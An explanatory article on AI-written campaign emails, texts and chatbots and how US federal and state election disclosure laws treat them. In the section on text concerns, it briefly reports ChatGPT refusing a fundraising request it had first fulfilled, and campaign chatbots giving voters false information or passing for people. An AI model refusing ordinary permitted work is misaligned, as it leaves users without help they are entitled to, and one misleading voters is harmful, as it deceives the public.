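# AI-written campaign messages and election disclosure law

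## What are AI-written campaign messages, and what does election disclosure law normally disclose?

AI-written campaign messages are emails, text messages, advertisements, social media posts and chatbot replies for which a language model drafted all or most of the text. A language model is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that has learned from a very large amount of text how to write on request. A fundraising email still counts as AI-written if a campaign aide changes a few phrases in the model's draft before sending it, but not if the aide writes the email and has the model trim it.

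Election disclosure law, which is much older than AI-written messages, requires people who spend money on elections to tell the public who they are and what they spent. Since 2019, many US states have also required labels on messages that AI generated or altered. Legislators wrote most of those rules with faked pictures, videos and voices in mind. Whether a campaign must disclose anything about AI-written text is a separate and less settled question.

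### What the models write

Most AI-written campaign messages look like ordinary campaign mail. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist who advises campaigns on AI, told the Washington Post in 2026 that campaigns mostly use it for emails, ad copy and scripts, and that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI'" (quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters*, 2026). The classic case is the fundraising email, which runs a few paragraphs in the first person over the candidate's name and ends with a request for money. Vendors were offering AI versions by 2024, when Brad Parscale, the digital strategist of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, was promoting customized emails from his company Campaign Nucleus, according to ABC News' *Brad Parscale helped Trump win in 2016 using Facebook ads*.

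Ad copy is the wording of a paid advertisement, and a script is what a candidate or an actor reads aloud in one. When AI helps write a script, the voter hears a real person and cannot tell that a model was involved. According to Sridhar's *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), campaigns now use AI to generate scripts, translations, and hundreds of versions of a single approved ad for different audiences. Deseret News (2026) reported that some campaigns have used AI for entire websites, mail pieces, and speeches.

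When a campaign uses a chatbot, voters usually read its replies before anyone on the campaign does. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person usually writes and sends the opening text, which one vendor, Convos, advises keeping to a sentence, an introduction and a question. If the voter replies, the model answers using the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points. During the 2026 race for a seat on the Wisconsin Supreme Court, a group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to text more than a million voters on behalf of Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. Deseret News reported that the texts led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or roughly one for every hundred voters. Wisconsin Public Radio printed one of the messages, which introduced its sender as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions any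 time".

Other products reply in the candidate's voice. IONCandidate, from the companies Subtext and aKillion, uses a "candidate persona" that draws on the campaign's platform, voting record and approved messaging. Subtext advertises that the persona needs no manual oversight, although CMOtech US, a trade site, reported that the system passes sensitive or complex exchanges to staff. A few days before the election, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, was "personally pretty against AI" but that his campaign was using chatbots to text voters.

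### How common it is

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the profession's trade body, surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026. In AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 57% reported using AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier, and 83% reported using it at least weekly, up from 59%. Among Republican consultants, 64% used it daily, compared with 49% of Democrats. Party policy may explain some of that gap. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that the Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks.

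Consultants who use AI every day may not use it to write to voters. When the association asked for the most valuable ways AI had helped, 38% of members chose drafting proposals, presentations and internal client materials, and 37% chose summarizing or analyzing large amounts of material. Only 20% chose writing copy for emails, texts or fundraising appeals, and 19% chose ad scripts, talking points or speeches. The figure for emails, texts and appeals was 26% in the previous year's survey, AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025). This drop does not show that consultants were using AI less for such writing. A six-point difference between two samples of about 200 people could be due to chance, and the question was about value rather than use. A consultant who has a model write every email but finds it more helpful for research might have left that option out.

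The survey also covered consultants rather than campaigns. More than half of the respondents were owners or partners of their firms, and 38% were based in or around Washington, D.C. It leaves out a school board candidate who writes her own appeals with a free chatbot, while one consultant in the sample may write for a dozen campaigns and another for none. Anchor Change, a technology policy consultancy, asked campaign professionals more directly about their AI use in May 2026. Of those who answered, 59% used AI for drafting and 18% for chatbots or automated replies to voters. The sample was only 68 people, and "drafting" can mean writing an internal memo.

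Collecting the messages is a better way to learn what voters receive. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) gathered websites, emails and posts on X from a pool of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025, and ran the text through a commercial AI detector. It flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 samples as wholly or partly AI-written, including 8.2% of the X posts, 7.5% of the website text and 3.7% of the emails. The email figure is based on 2,076 messages from a public archive. The data stop before the 2026 midterms and exclude phone text messages, chatbot conversations and anything shorter than 70 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the study misses the products that have drawn the most attention since. The study found that the amount of detectable AI content rose between 2024 and 2025 in races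 for the US House and the state legislatures.

### Who paid, what they spent, and how they made it

A sponsor disclaimer is the "paid for by" line on an advertisement or mailing. Sridhar notes that the federal disclaimer for internet ads states who paid for the ad and whether the candidate authorized it. This is useful to voters because praise for a pipeline reads differently once they know that a pipeline company bought it.

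Spending reports are the lists of payments that campaigns and political committees file with a public agency. They let reporters and rivals see how money was spent, and they sometimes incidentally reveal the use of AI. The Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 cycle. The largest political spender on the company's products was the Republican National Committee, at roughly $9,700, according to the extract in Slashdot. That is a tiny sum for a national party. Writing with a model costs so little that spending reports are a poor way to find AI-written text. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that a candidate who uses a free tool has no payment to report, and that campaigns can lump AI software together with other technical expenses. They found 129 candidates in their data who had reported spending on AI tools, mostly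 for outreach or logistics. The detector found no AI content from about half of them.

An AI-use label is a statement on the message itself that AI generated or altered it. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Elections*, a report for the National Conference of State Legislatures, Hooshidary and Kuckuk (2024) liken the label to the sponsor disclaimer, since both put a line of text on an ad. The two are alike mostly in form, because a disclaimer identifies an interested party while a label describes how the message was produced.

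Suppose a candidate's committee pays a freelance writer $1,500 for a fundraising letter that goes out over the candidate's signature. The letter carries the line "Paid for by Friends of Jane Doe", and the committee's report lists the payments to the writer, the printer and the post office. Neither discloses that Jane Doe did not write the letter, and few donors would expect that disclosure. If a language model writes the same letter, the disclaimer stays the same, and the $1,500 entry is replaced by a small subscription fee or disappears. An AI-use label would give the donor a fact about authorship that campaigns have never had to give about their human ghostwriters. Anyone who wants a label on text therefore has to explain why a machine ghostwriter differs from a human one.

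### Why lawmakers began with deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered by AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. In early 2024, people in New Hampshire received a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, telling them not to vote. The state had no law on AI in political messages at the time, so its attorney general charged the consultant behind the calls with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Hooshidary and Kuckuk). New Hampshire enacted a disclosure requirement a few months later. Oregon's legislators also acted that year, fearing a flood of fake media that would show candidates doing or saying things they never had (OPB, 2026).

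People treat a recording as evidence of what someone said. If they hear the president's voice on the phone, they conclude that the president said those words, and if the recording is fake, even a sensible listener will be wrong. A written appeal is not evidence of this kind. Readers know that somebody wrote it to win a vote or a donation, and they can weigh its argument without knowing who the writer was.

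Consultants make a similar distinction. In AAPC's 2025 survey, 69% considered it ethical to have AI draft fundraising emails that mimic a candidate's tone and personal voice. Only 10% considered it ethical to use, without disclosure, a realistic AI recording of a candidate reading a quotation the candidate had actually given to a printed article. With disclosure, the figure rose to 42%.

Text can also deceive, for example by inventing a quotation or giving the wrong date for the election. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency counted text models among the known means of disrupting the 2024 vote, alongside deepfakes and cloned voices, and gave the example of chatbots that misstate when and where to vote. But the harm comes from the false information, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and an AI-use label would not correct it.

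The early statutes focused on the evidence problem. Texas's 2019 law defined deepfakes as videos only. In June 2026, Sridhar counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes. Most of those with campaign rules required a label only on ads that depict a candidate doing or saying something they didn't, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

### What worries people about text

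Guterman notes in *AI on the Ballot*, an account of a panel at Harvard's Ash Center, that concern about AI in politics has since widened from deepfakes to how campaigns operate and candidates communicate. With written messages, people worry less about false evidence than about volume, tailoring, and machines that pass for people.

A ghostwriter can write a few letters a day, and someone on the campaign will probably read them. One texting firm, Vector Political, told NPR that by July 2026 it had sent 2.5 million messages and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. No staff member could check that many replies before they went out. Opponents and reporters would challenge a false claim in a television ad, but they never see a private exchange unless a voter shares it. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win runs texting programs for progressive groups, warned that chatbots can give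 out false information and that users can lead them into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. The same speed is coming to canvassing. Anchor Change describes a system in development that transcribes a canvasser's voice memo after a doorstep visit, notes what the voter cared about, and writes a ready-to-send follow-up message in the candidate's style.

Campaigns have long tailored their messages, but writing a different letter for every kind of voter used to be expensive. When the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office, it at first produced several but later refused the same request. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) cites an experiment in which messages that ChatGPT had fitted to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones. Chatbots also collect information for future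 tailoring. IONCandidate adds each exchange to an individual voter file, according to CMOtech US. A plain AI-use label would not disclose that the recipient's neighbors got a different message, which facts about the recipient shaped this one, or that a chatbot exchange was added to a voter file.

Concern about machines passing for people predates the current boom in campaign texting. In December 2023, a Pennsylvania congressional candidate, Shamaine Daniels, used an AI caller named Ashley to phone and converse with thousands of voters, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that campaigns should disclose immediately that a voter is talking to a persuasive bot. He does not think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters at all. He said a disclaimer would make the practice much better but would defeat the original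 purpose of texting voters. Justice has a stake in the matter because his firm sells the older kind of texting, and sellers of AI texting have a stake too. The startup in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* said that, anecdotally, some people are more willing to reply and to talk at length when they know they are dealing with an AI.

Justice asks for identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. This differs from an AI-use label, which tells people that AI was used to write a message. If a volunteer pastes a model's paragraph into a text, the voter receives AI-written words but is still talking to a person. When a bot sends only sentences written by campaign staff, the voter is dealing with an AI system even though people wrote the words.

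## What does US federal law require?

Federal law does not require a campaign to say that AI wrote an email, text message or ad. But it requires campaigns to say who paid for many of their messages, bans some kinds of impersonation, and restricts phone calls that use artificial voices. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers campaign finance law in races for president and Congress, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting and telephones.

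### Who must carry a sponsor disclaimer

A federal statute, 52 U.S.C. 30120, requires "paid for by" disclaimers, and an FEC regulation, 11 CFR 110.11, sets out the details. According to eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, the government's online text of the regulation, the widest duty falls on political committees, the registered bodies through which candidates, parties and other groups raise and spend election money. A committee must put a disclaimer on all its "public communications", on its websites and apps, and on any email it sends in more than 500 substantially similar copies.

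Everyone else, from labor unions to private citizens, needs a disclaimer in fewer cases. Their public communications need one if they urge people to elect or defeat a particular candidate or ask for contributions. "Electioneering communications", which are broadcast, cable or satellite ads that refer to a federal candidate shortly before an election, also need one.

The disclaimer's wording depends on who paid for the ad and whether the candidate authorized it. For a candidate's own ad, the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers* gives the example "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee." An outside group must give its full name and a street address, phone number or web address, and say that no candidate authorized the ad. If the full disclaimer would fill more than a quarter of an online ad, the sponsor can give just its name, with a link or pop-up that shows the rest in one step.

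On radio and television, candidates must also say in their own voice that they approved the message. This "stand by your ad" rule is the closest federal disclaimer law comes to addressing authorship, but it requires only a statement of approval. A candidate who approves a script written by ChatGPT can truthfully say "I approved this message". The rule does not apply to internet ads, emails or texts.

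### Emails, unpaid posts and text messages

Whether a campaign message needs a disclaimer depends largely on whether it is a "public communication". eCFR's *Public communication* defines the term to include broadcasts, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings, phone banks and other advertising to the general public. Internet material counts only if someone pays to place or promote it on another person's website, app or platform. A campaign's Facebook post is therefore a public communication only if someone pays to promote it, in which case it needs a disclaimer.

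The FEC deliberately left unpaid blogs, emails and personal websites out of its definition of "public communication" when it wrote its internet rules in 2006, and its 2022 revision still covered only paid placements. So a private supporter who has a model write a hundred posts a day, and publishes them without paying to place them, doesn't have to include a federal disclaimer. But a political committee's own website must carry a disclaimer, whether or not it has a chatbot.

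The email rule is built around a committee writing one letter and sending it to many people. Under the definition for postal mass mailings reproduced by FindLaw, letters are substantially similar if they share a template or language and differ only in minor ways, such as the recipient's name or occupation. A model can give each recipient a different argument about a different issue. The disclaimer regulation does not define "substantially similar" for email. If the postal definition carries over, emails that differ only in the voter's name and town are clearly substantially similar, but 10,000 emails that a model composed separately may not be. A committee would gain little by testing this, since the disclaimer is easy to include.

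It is less clear whether text messages need a disclaimer. The FEC's regulation and current guidance list many media but do not mention texts. In 2002 the commission told Target Wireless that short text-message ads could go without a disclaimer, under the same exception that covers pens and bumper stickers. Phones then displayed at most 160 characters, so that reasoning looks weak for a modern text of several sentences. The phone bank rule, which covers more than 500 substantially similar calls within 30 days, does not settle the question either. Even if a text counts as a call, a chatbot that answers each voter's own question may not be sending substantially similar messages.

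### Pretending to speak for another candidate

One part of federal election law, 52 U.S.C. 30124, covers AI-written text. It bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently presenting themselves as "speaking or writing or otherwise acting" for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The FEC interprets "damaging" as intended to suppress votes for the victim. The statute also bars anyone, not just candidates and their agents, from posing as a candidate's or party's representative to raise money.

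These bans leave gaps. Suppose an independent group has a model write a letter in which a candidate appears to quit the race, and mails it to the candidate's supporters. The first ban does not apply, because the group is not a rival candidate or a rival's agent. The second applies only if the letter asks for money. A campaign that has a model write in its own candidate's voice breaks neither ban, because it has authority to speak for that candidate.

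In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the FEC to say in its regulations that the law covers deliberately deceptive AI content. According to the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the proposed rule would have applied to candidates who misrepresent their opponents through deliberately false AI-generated content, unless the message clearly disclosed that the content was AI-generated and did not show real events. The wording was not limited to pictures and sound, so it could have covered a forged written statement, but an honest fundraising email written by a chatbot would not have needed the disclosure.

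After receiving more than 2,000 comments, the FEC declined to write a new regulation on September 19, 2024. The vote was 3 to 1 with two abstentions, according to AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. The commissioners then voted 5 to 1 to approve the notice closing the petition and an interpretive rule, which states how an agency reads existing law. FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) calls the statute "technology neutral". The legal question is whether a person falsely claims to act for someone else, regardless of whether they do so with AI-assisted media, a forged signature or a plain false statement. The document also says that it does not bind the commission or the public and creates no new duties.

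Two Democratic commissioners, Lindenbaum and Broussard, called the interpretive rule an important and bipartisan step in their *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, had already complained in the group's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that the agency was about to "punt on a simple request".

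The interpretive rule leaves the petition's main case open. Suppose an ad shows a fake Jones confessing to a crime and ends with "Paid for by Smith for Congress". Weissman would argue that Smith is falsely attributing words to Jones, which is exactly what the statute forbids. Smith's lawyer would answer that the ad openly names its sponsor, so nobody has posed as Jones's representative. The FEC said it would decide such questions case by case.

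### A commission that could not decide cases

The FEC lost its quorum in April 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired the Democrat Ellen Weintraub (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). The commission has six seats and needs four commissioners to issue rules or advisory opinions or to approve enforcement, so it could no longer do any of these. Another Republican left five months later, and since then only Broussard and Lindenbaum have remained. The lapse is the longest in the agency's history.

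The law stayed in force. Garrett (2025), writing for the Congressional Research Service, notes that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases and that the FEC can enforce the rules once it has a quorum again. But by December 2026 the FEC had more than 300 enforcement matters pending, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Throughout the 2026 midterm year, campaigns could not get an advisory opinion on whether their chatbots' texts needed a disclaimer. The FEC also could not update its own disclaimer guidance after a Supreme Court ruling on party spending in June.

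Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the commission in February 2026. The Senate was due to vote on them on December 7, in a package of more than 100 nominees, and Greenwood expected it to confirm them. Their confirmation would bring the commission to four members, two from each party. Because the commission needs four votes to adopt an AI rule or open an enforcement case, all four members would have to agree.

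### Calls, broadcasts and texts at the FCC

The FCC's authority over political calls comes from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The law requires callers to get a person's prior consent before calling their cell phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice, or using an autodialer to call or text it (Alliance for Justice, *Robocalling Rules*, 2025). People who receive unlawful calls or texts can sue for $500 per call or text, or $1,500 if the violation was willful or knowing.

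In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial. An AI caller like Ashley, which phoned Pennsylvania voters in 2023, therefore needs each person's consent in advance. Chiacchiaro points out in *Generative AI and Electoral Communications* that a campaign could still use the same abilities, such as Ashley's command of twenty or more languages, in a text-based chatbot.

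Text messages don't use a voice, so the consent rule applies to them only if the sender uses an autodialer. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that stores or produces phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns normally text numbers from voter lists instead. Some recipients have sued, arguing that software that shuffles a list also qualifies, and a few trial courts have let such suits proceed. Every federal appeals court to consider the argument has rejected it, including one in a case against the Montgomery County Democratic Committee. A campaign therefore needs permission to call a voter's cell phone with an AI-generated voice, but usually doesn't need it to send the same words by text.

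The FCC then proposed two disclosure rules in 2024. The first would have required radio and television stations to ask advertisers whether a political ad contained AI-generated content and, if so, to announce it on air and record it in their public files. It would have applied to ads from candidates and outside groups. But the proposed definition of AI-generated content covered images, audio and video, so an ad with a real candidate reading an AI-written script would not have required an announcement.

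Petro and Bartlett, in *AI in Political Advertising*, describe the dispute that followed over which agency had authority. Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's chairman, wrote to the FCC that only his agency could regulate disclaimers on political communications. Brendan Carr, then one of the FCC's Republican commissioners, doubted that the law gave the FCC this power. He also objected that the rule would burden broadcasters while leaving competing streaming services largely alone.

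The second proposal, on AI-generated calls and texts, came closest to covering machine-written messages. Its definition of an "AI-generated call" included any text produced with machine learning, including large language models, but the duties it imposed were narrower. Callers using an AI voice would have had to say so at the start of each call. Senders using an autodialer for texts would have had to warn people, when asking for consent, that messages might include AI-generated content. Since few campaign texts are autodialed under the Supreme Court's reading, most AI-written ones would probably have gone out unlabeled.

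Political consultants read the proposal more broadly. AAPC's *The Future of Political Texting* told members that the FCC wanted a disclaimer at the start of any AI-generated communication. It objected that the definition could cover a campaign that used AI only to draft a script for volunteers to send by hand. It also warned that small campaigns would struggle with the cost, that voters would delete messages before reaching the point, and that the rule could infringe on protected political speech.

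The complaint about volunteers is the strongest, because a definition that broad puts a volunteer who uses an AI-written draft in the same category as a bot. The complaint about cost is weaker, because adding a sentence to a text costs little. A campaign might get fewer replies, but that would affect rich and poor campaigns alike.

The FCC had adopted neither proposal when Carr became its chairman in January 2025. He objected to the on-air notice, so it is unlikely to return while he leads the agency. The future of the proposal on calls and texts is less clear, but it has no legal force unless the commission adopts it.

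### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed their own rules since 2023. Most of the bills follow the deepfake model, but Hooshidary and Kuckuk describe one that goes much further.

| Bill | What it would do | Does it cover AI-written text? |
|---|---|---|
| REAL Political Advertisements Act (2023) | Require a disclaimer on political ads with AI-generated images or video | No |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (2023) | Ban materially deceptive AI-generated audio and visual media about federal candidates | No |
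| Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act (2023) | Make it a crime to distribute paid political messages with materially deceptive AI audio | No |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act (2024) | Require a disclaimer on ads substantially generated by AI; the House version adds reports to the FEC on the tools used | Not in the Senate version, which concerns images, audio and video |
| Securing Elections From AI Deception Act (2024) | Require campaigns and outside groups to disclose AI use in creating or editing any content shared with the public | Yes |

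The last of these would cover fundraising emails, social media posts and chatbot replies. It would also cover an email that an aide wrote alone and then asked a model to shorten. Because so many consultants use AI every day, a label that broad could end up on nearly everything a campaign sends, and voters would learn little from it.

According to Petro and Bartlett, the QUIET Act, a bill about robocalls in general, would have required anyone behind a robocall that uses AI to mimic a human voice to disclose the AI use at the start of "those calls and texts". This requirement is closer to identity disclosure than to a label on authorship. Petro and Bartlett thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

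All of these bills died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, reintroduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act that year, still aimed at audio and visual fakes. Before the 2026 midterms, Public Citizen was still complaining in its statement *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* that the federal government had failed to act on political deepfakes.

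### Could federal law override the states?

State law matters more because there is so little federal law on AI in campaigns, but federal law already limits state law in places through preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. Under FEC guidance, the authorization notice on an ad that concerns only federal candidates does not have to comply with state or local disclaimer laws. A Senate candidate could argue that a state's AI-use label is also a disclaimer requirement of this kind. The state could answer that the label deals with deception, which the federal disclaimer rules do not address. Some states avoid the argument by leaving federal races out of their AI laws. Petro and Bartlett consider it uncertain whether the other states can enforce their AI laws against super PACs and other outside sponsors of federal ads.

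Section 315 of the Communications Act bars broadcast stations from censoring ads that candidates buy, so a state probably cannot punish a station for airing one without an AI label. This protection does not cover ads from outside groups.

Republicans in Washington have also tried to override state AI laws as a whole. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems for ten years. The provision had no exception for election laws. A state could have argued that a rule on campaign ads regulates advertisers rather than AI systems, but it would probably have had to win that argument in court. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

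In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked White House advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The order listed kinds of state law that the bill should not preempt, including those on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. Election laws were not on the list, although other topics could be added.

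An executive order alone cannot cancel a state statute. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Public Citizen reported in 2026 that the administration and some Republicans in Congress were still pushing for preemption, and urged Congress to protect the states' authority over AI.

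## How do US state laws on AI in campaign material work?

States have written most of the American rules on AI in campaign material. In June 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws. Of these, 28 required a label, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned certain deepfakes even if labeled. These figures come from the National Conference of State Legislatures, as cited by Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). In August, 29 of the 31 states had laws in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*. Federal courts had permanently blocked laws in the other two, California and Hawaii.

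*Deepfakes in Elections* (Kuckuk, 2025), a presentation to Utah legislators, lists audio, images and video as the media that state deepfake laws mention. A fundraising email written by ChatGPT is outside most of these laws, though it is less clear whether New York's statute and California's AB 2355 cover written text. A state that wanted to regulate such emails would probably start from existing deepfake laws.

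Texas and California passed the first of these laws in 2019, and most of the others date from 2024 or later. Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists five states that passed laws in 2026: Maine, Tennessee and Vermont in March, Maryland in May, and Louisiana in June. Nevada passed its law in June 2025, and WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. Louisiana's governor vetoed two such bills in 2024, and Virginia's vetoed two in 2025.

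### Oregon and California

The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1571* (2024) requires a campaign message with synthetic media to disclose the manipulation, and nothing in it forbids a fake that does so. The Oregon Secretary of State's *2024 Synopsis of Oregon Election Laws* (2024) also describes the law as a disclosure requirement, and an Oregon Legislature committee summary lists "requiring disclosure and not banning the use" among the issues members discussed. *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, mistakenly puts Oregon with Maryland, Minnesota and Texas among the states that ban deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer.

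A federal court has blocked two 2024 California laws. One of them, AB 2655, required large online platforms to block or label deceptive election content. On August 20, 2025, Judge John Mendez permanently barred the state from enforcing it against X Corp. and Rumble, which had sued, according to the order quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. He relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

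AB 2839 applied to people who distribute deceptive election media, and Mendez blocked it nine days later on First Amendment grounds. *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent one of the plaintiffs, says the injunction protects all the plaintiffs. If so, it did not formally stop California from enforcing the law against anyone else. California appealed in September 2025, and the arguments the institute reports from that appeal concern AB 2655.

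Two other California laws stayed in force. AB 2355 requires political committees to label ads that AI generated or substantially altered. The state's older deepfake law, from 2019, bans distributing deceptive audio or visual media with actual malice to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive voters, unless the media carries a disclosure. That law was due to expire at the start of 2027, but in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 686, which extends it to 2031, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026).

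Newsom signed AB 502 the same day, rewriting the section of the elections code at issue in the AB 2839 case. The bill, whose text is in GovBuddy's *AB 502*, took effect immediately so that it would apply to the November 3 election. The new version covers the 30 days before an election instead of 120, exempts obvious satire even if it has no label, and no longer lets everyone who receives a deepfake sue. Axios' count of 29 states was made too early to include it.

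### Labels, bans, and labels as a defense

In a labeling state such as Oregon, a campaign that uses a deepfake breaks the law if it doesn't disclose the manipulation. Alabama's law has nearly the same effect. According to the law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, Alabama prohibits people from distributing deceptive AI-generated media intended to influence an election, but adding a disclaimer is a defense.

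An ad would carry the same label in Oregon and Alabama, but the state has to prove more in an Alabama case. Oregon officials need to show that a message contained synthetic media and lacked a disclosure. An Alabama prosecutor also has to prove that the purpose was to influence an election. In Alabama, a first offense is a misdemeanor and a repeat offense is a felony.

Maryland, Minnesota and Texas go further. Suppose a video with a clear AI label shows a candidate for governor confessing to a bribe that never happened. In Louisiana, the label would satisfy the disclosure law, though the video might break another law. In Maryland, Langehennig explains, the label alone would not make the video lawful. Minnesota prohibits circulating unauthorized deepfakes of candidates with intent to injure the candidate or influence the election, even with a disclosure.

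California's AB 502 is closer to a ban than its reputation as a disclosure law suggests. It exempts fake footage labeled as manipulated only when candidates fake footage of themselves, and it exempts satire that carries a similar label. An attack ad with fake footage of an opponent fits neither exception, even if it is clearly labeled. The sponsor could still argue that the label keeps a reasonable person from believing the footage is authentic, which would put the ad outside the law's definition of deceptive content.

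Supporters of labels want viewers to know what they are looking at. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, points out that a label tells viewers that an ad does not depict reality, and that campaigns are already familiar with sponsor disclaimers. Senator Aaron Woods, who backed Oregon's bill, said synthetic media can manipulate opinion in ways that "aren't immediately discernible to the average viewer", according to Bend Bulletin's *Oregon Senate passes bill cracking down on campaign deepfakes*. Labels also leave room for ads that use AI openly. In 2023 the Republican National Committee released an ad imagining the future after Joe Biden's reelection, with the notice "Built entirely with AI imagery."

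Supporters of bans think a label is too weak. Public Citizen warns that a deepfake could appear hours before an election, when nobody has time to debunk it. California's legislature says in its findings for AB 502 that a false impression of a candidate can last indefinitely. The timing argument is a good reason not to rely on reporters and opponents to rebut deepfakes, but it does not clearly favor a ban over a label, since viewers see the label along with the fake. The argument about lasting impressions supports a ban more strongly, if people remember the footage and forget the label.

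Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* reports that free speech advocates object that badly drafted laws can cover satire, commentary and news reporting, and that they depend on subjective judgments about what is deceptive. This objection is stronger against a ban than against a labeling law, because a satirist who is unsure whether a ban applies can stay safe only by not publishing. If the law only requires a label, the satirist can add it and publish, although the label may spoil the joke.

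Some state laws protect the person imitated in a fake rather than the voters who see it. In Montana and Virginia, a candidate can sue over an AI imitation much as a company would sue over a stolen trademark, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Hawaii passed a law of this type in the summer of 2026, after losing in court. It prohibits deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent.

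### What legislators wanted to prevent

Older laws already punish some election deception, so states might not have needed new ones. In *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, Goldberg (2025) investigated this by transcribing what legislators said at committee hearings on deepfake bills and sorting the risks they described into themes. Goldberg then used hearings and court cases to compare these risks with those that motivated older laws.

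The legislators worried about election security, reputations (including their own), and the information that reaches voters. On information, they were concerned with false or deceptive content, voters' right to true information, voters' right to know when someone has manipulated content, and campaigns' duty to be truthful. The older laws mostly covered other matters, such as voter intimidation, conspiracies against people's rights, robocalls, and interference with support for federal candidates.

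The closest match to the new deepfake laws was older laws on fraudulent misrepresentation, such as the federal ban on posing as another candidate. Some states also prohibit candidates from misrepresenting themselves in certain ways, but those laws do not cover every false depiction. Goldberg concludes that deepfakes pose a new kind of risk and that the new laws were necessary.

The study has stronger evidence that the older laws left a gap than that the gap was doing much harm. Hearing testimony shows which dangers legislators will name in public, but not how often those dangers occur. The concern with manipulation also helps explain why the statutes mostly leave out AI-written text. A right to know about manipulation makes sense for an altered recording, but a newly written email has no original to compare it with.

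### How the statutes differ

The table compares seven of the laws. For California it shows AB 502 only.

| State and year | Does a label make a deepfake lawful? | Election window | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona (2024) | Yes | 90 days | Distributor must know that the media is a deceptive deepfake |
| California (2026) | Only for satire and for candidates who fake themselves | 30 days; runs to 38 days after the vote for fakes of election officials and equipment | Exact rules on type size |
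| Colorado (2024) | Yes | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | Label must also appear in the metadata |
| Maryland (2026) | No | All year | Up to five years in prison |
| Oregon (2024) | Yes | All year | Civil penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Texas (2019) | No | 30 days | Covers video only |
| Vermont (2026) | Yes | 90 days | Label must deny that the events happened |

California's AB 2355 applies only to political committees, so it does not cover a private citizen who makes an AI ad unless that person qualifies as a committee. AB 502 applies to any "person, committee, or other entity". Oregon's requirement applies to the campaign message, regardless of who sends it or how little they spend.

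State laws also differ on whether they cover federal candidates. Louisiana's law excludes them, so it requires no warning on a fabricated video of a candidate for Congress. California's law expressly covers them, including presidential candidates on the state's ballot. Oregon's law appears to cover them too, since the secretary of state's office opened an investigation into videos from a congressional primary (Jefferson Public Radio, *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*, 2026).

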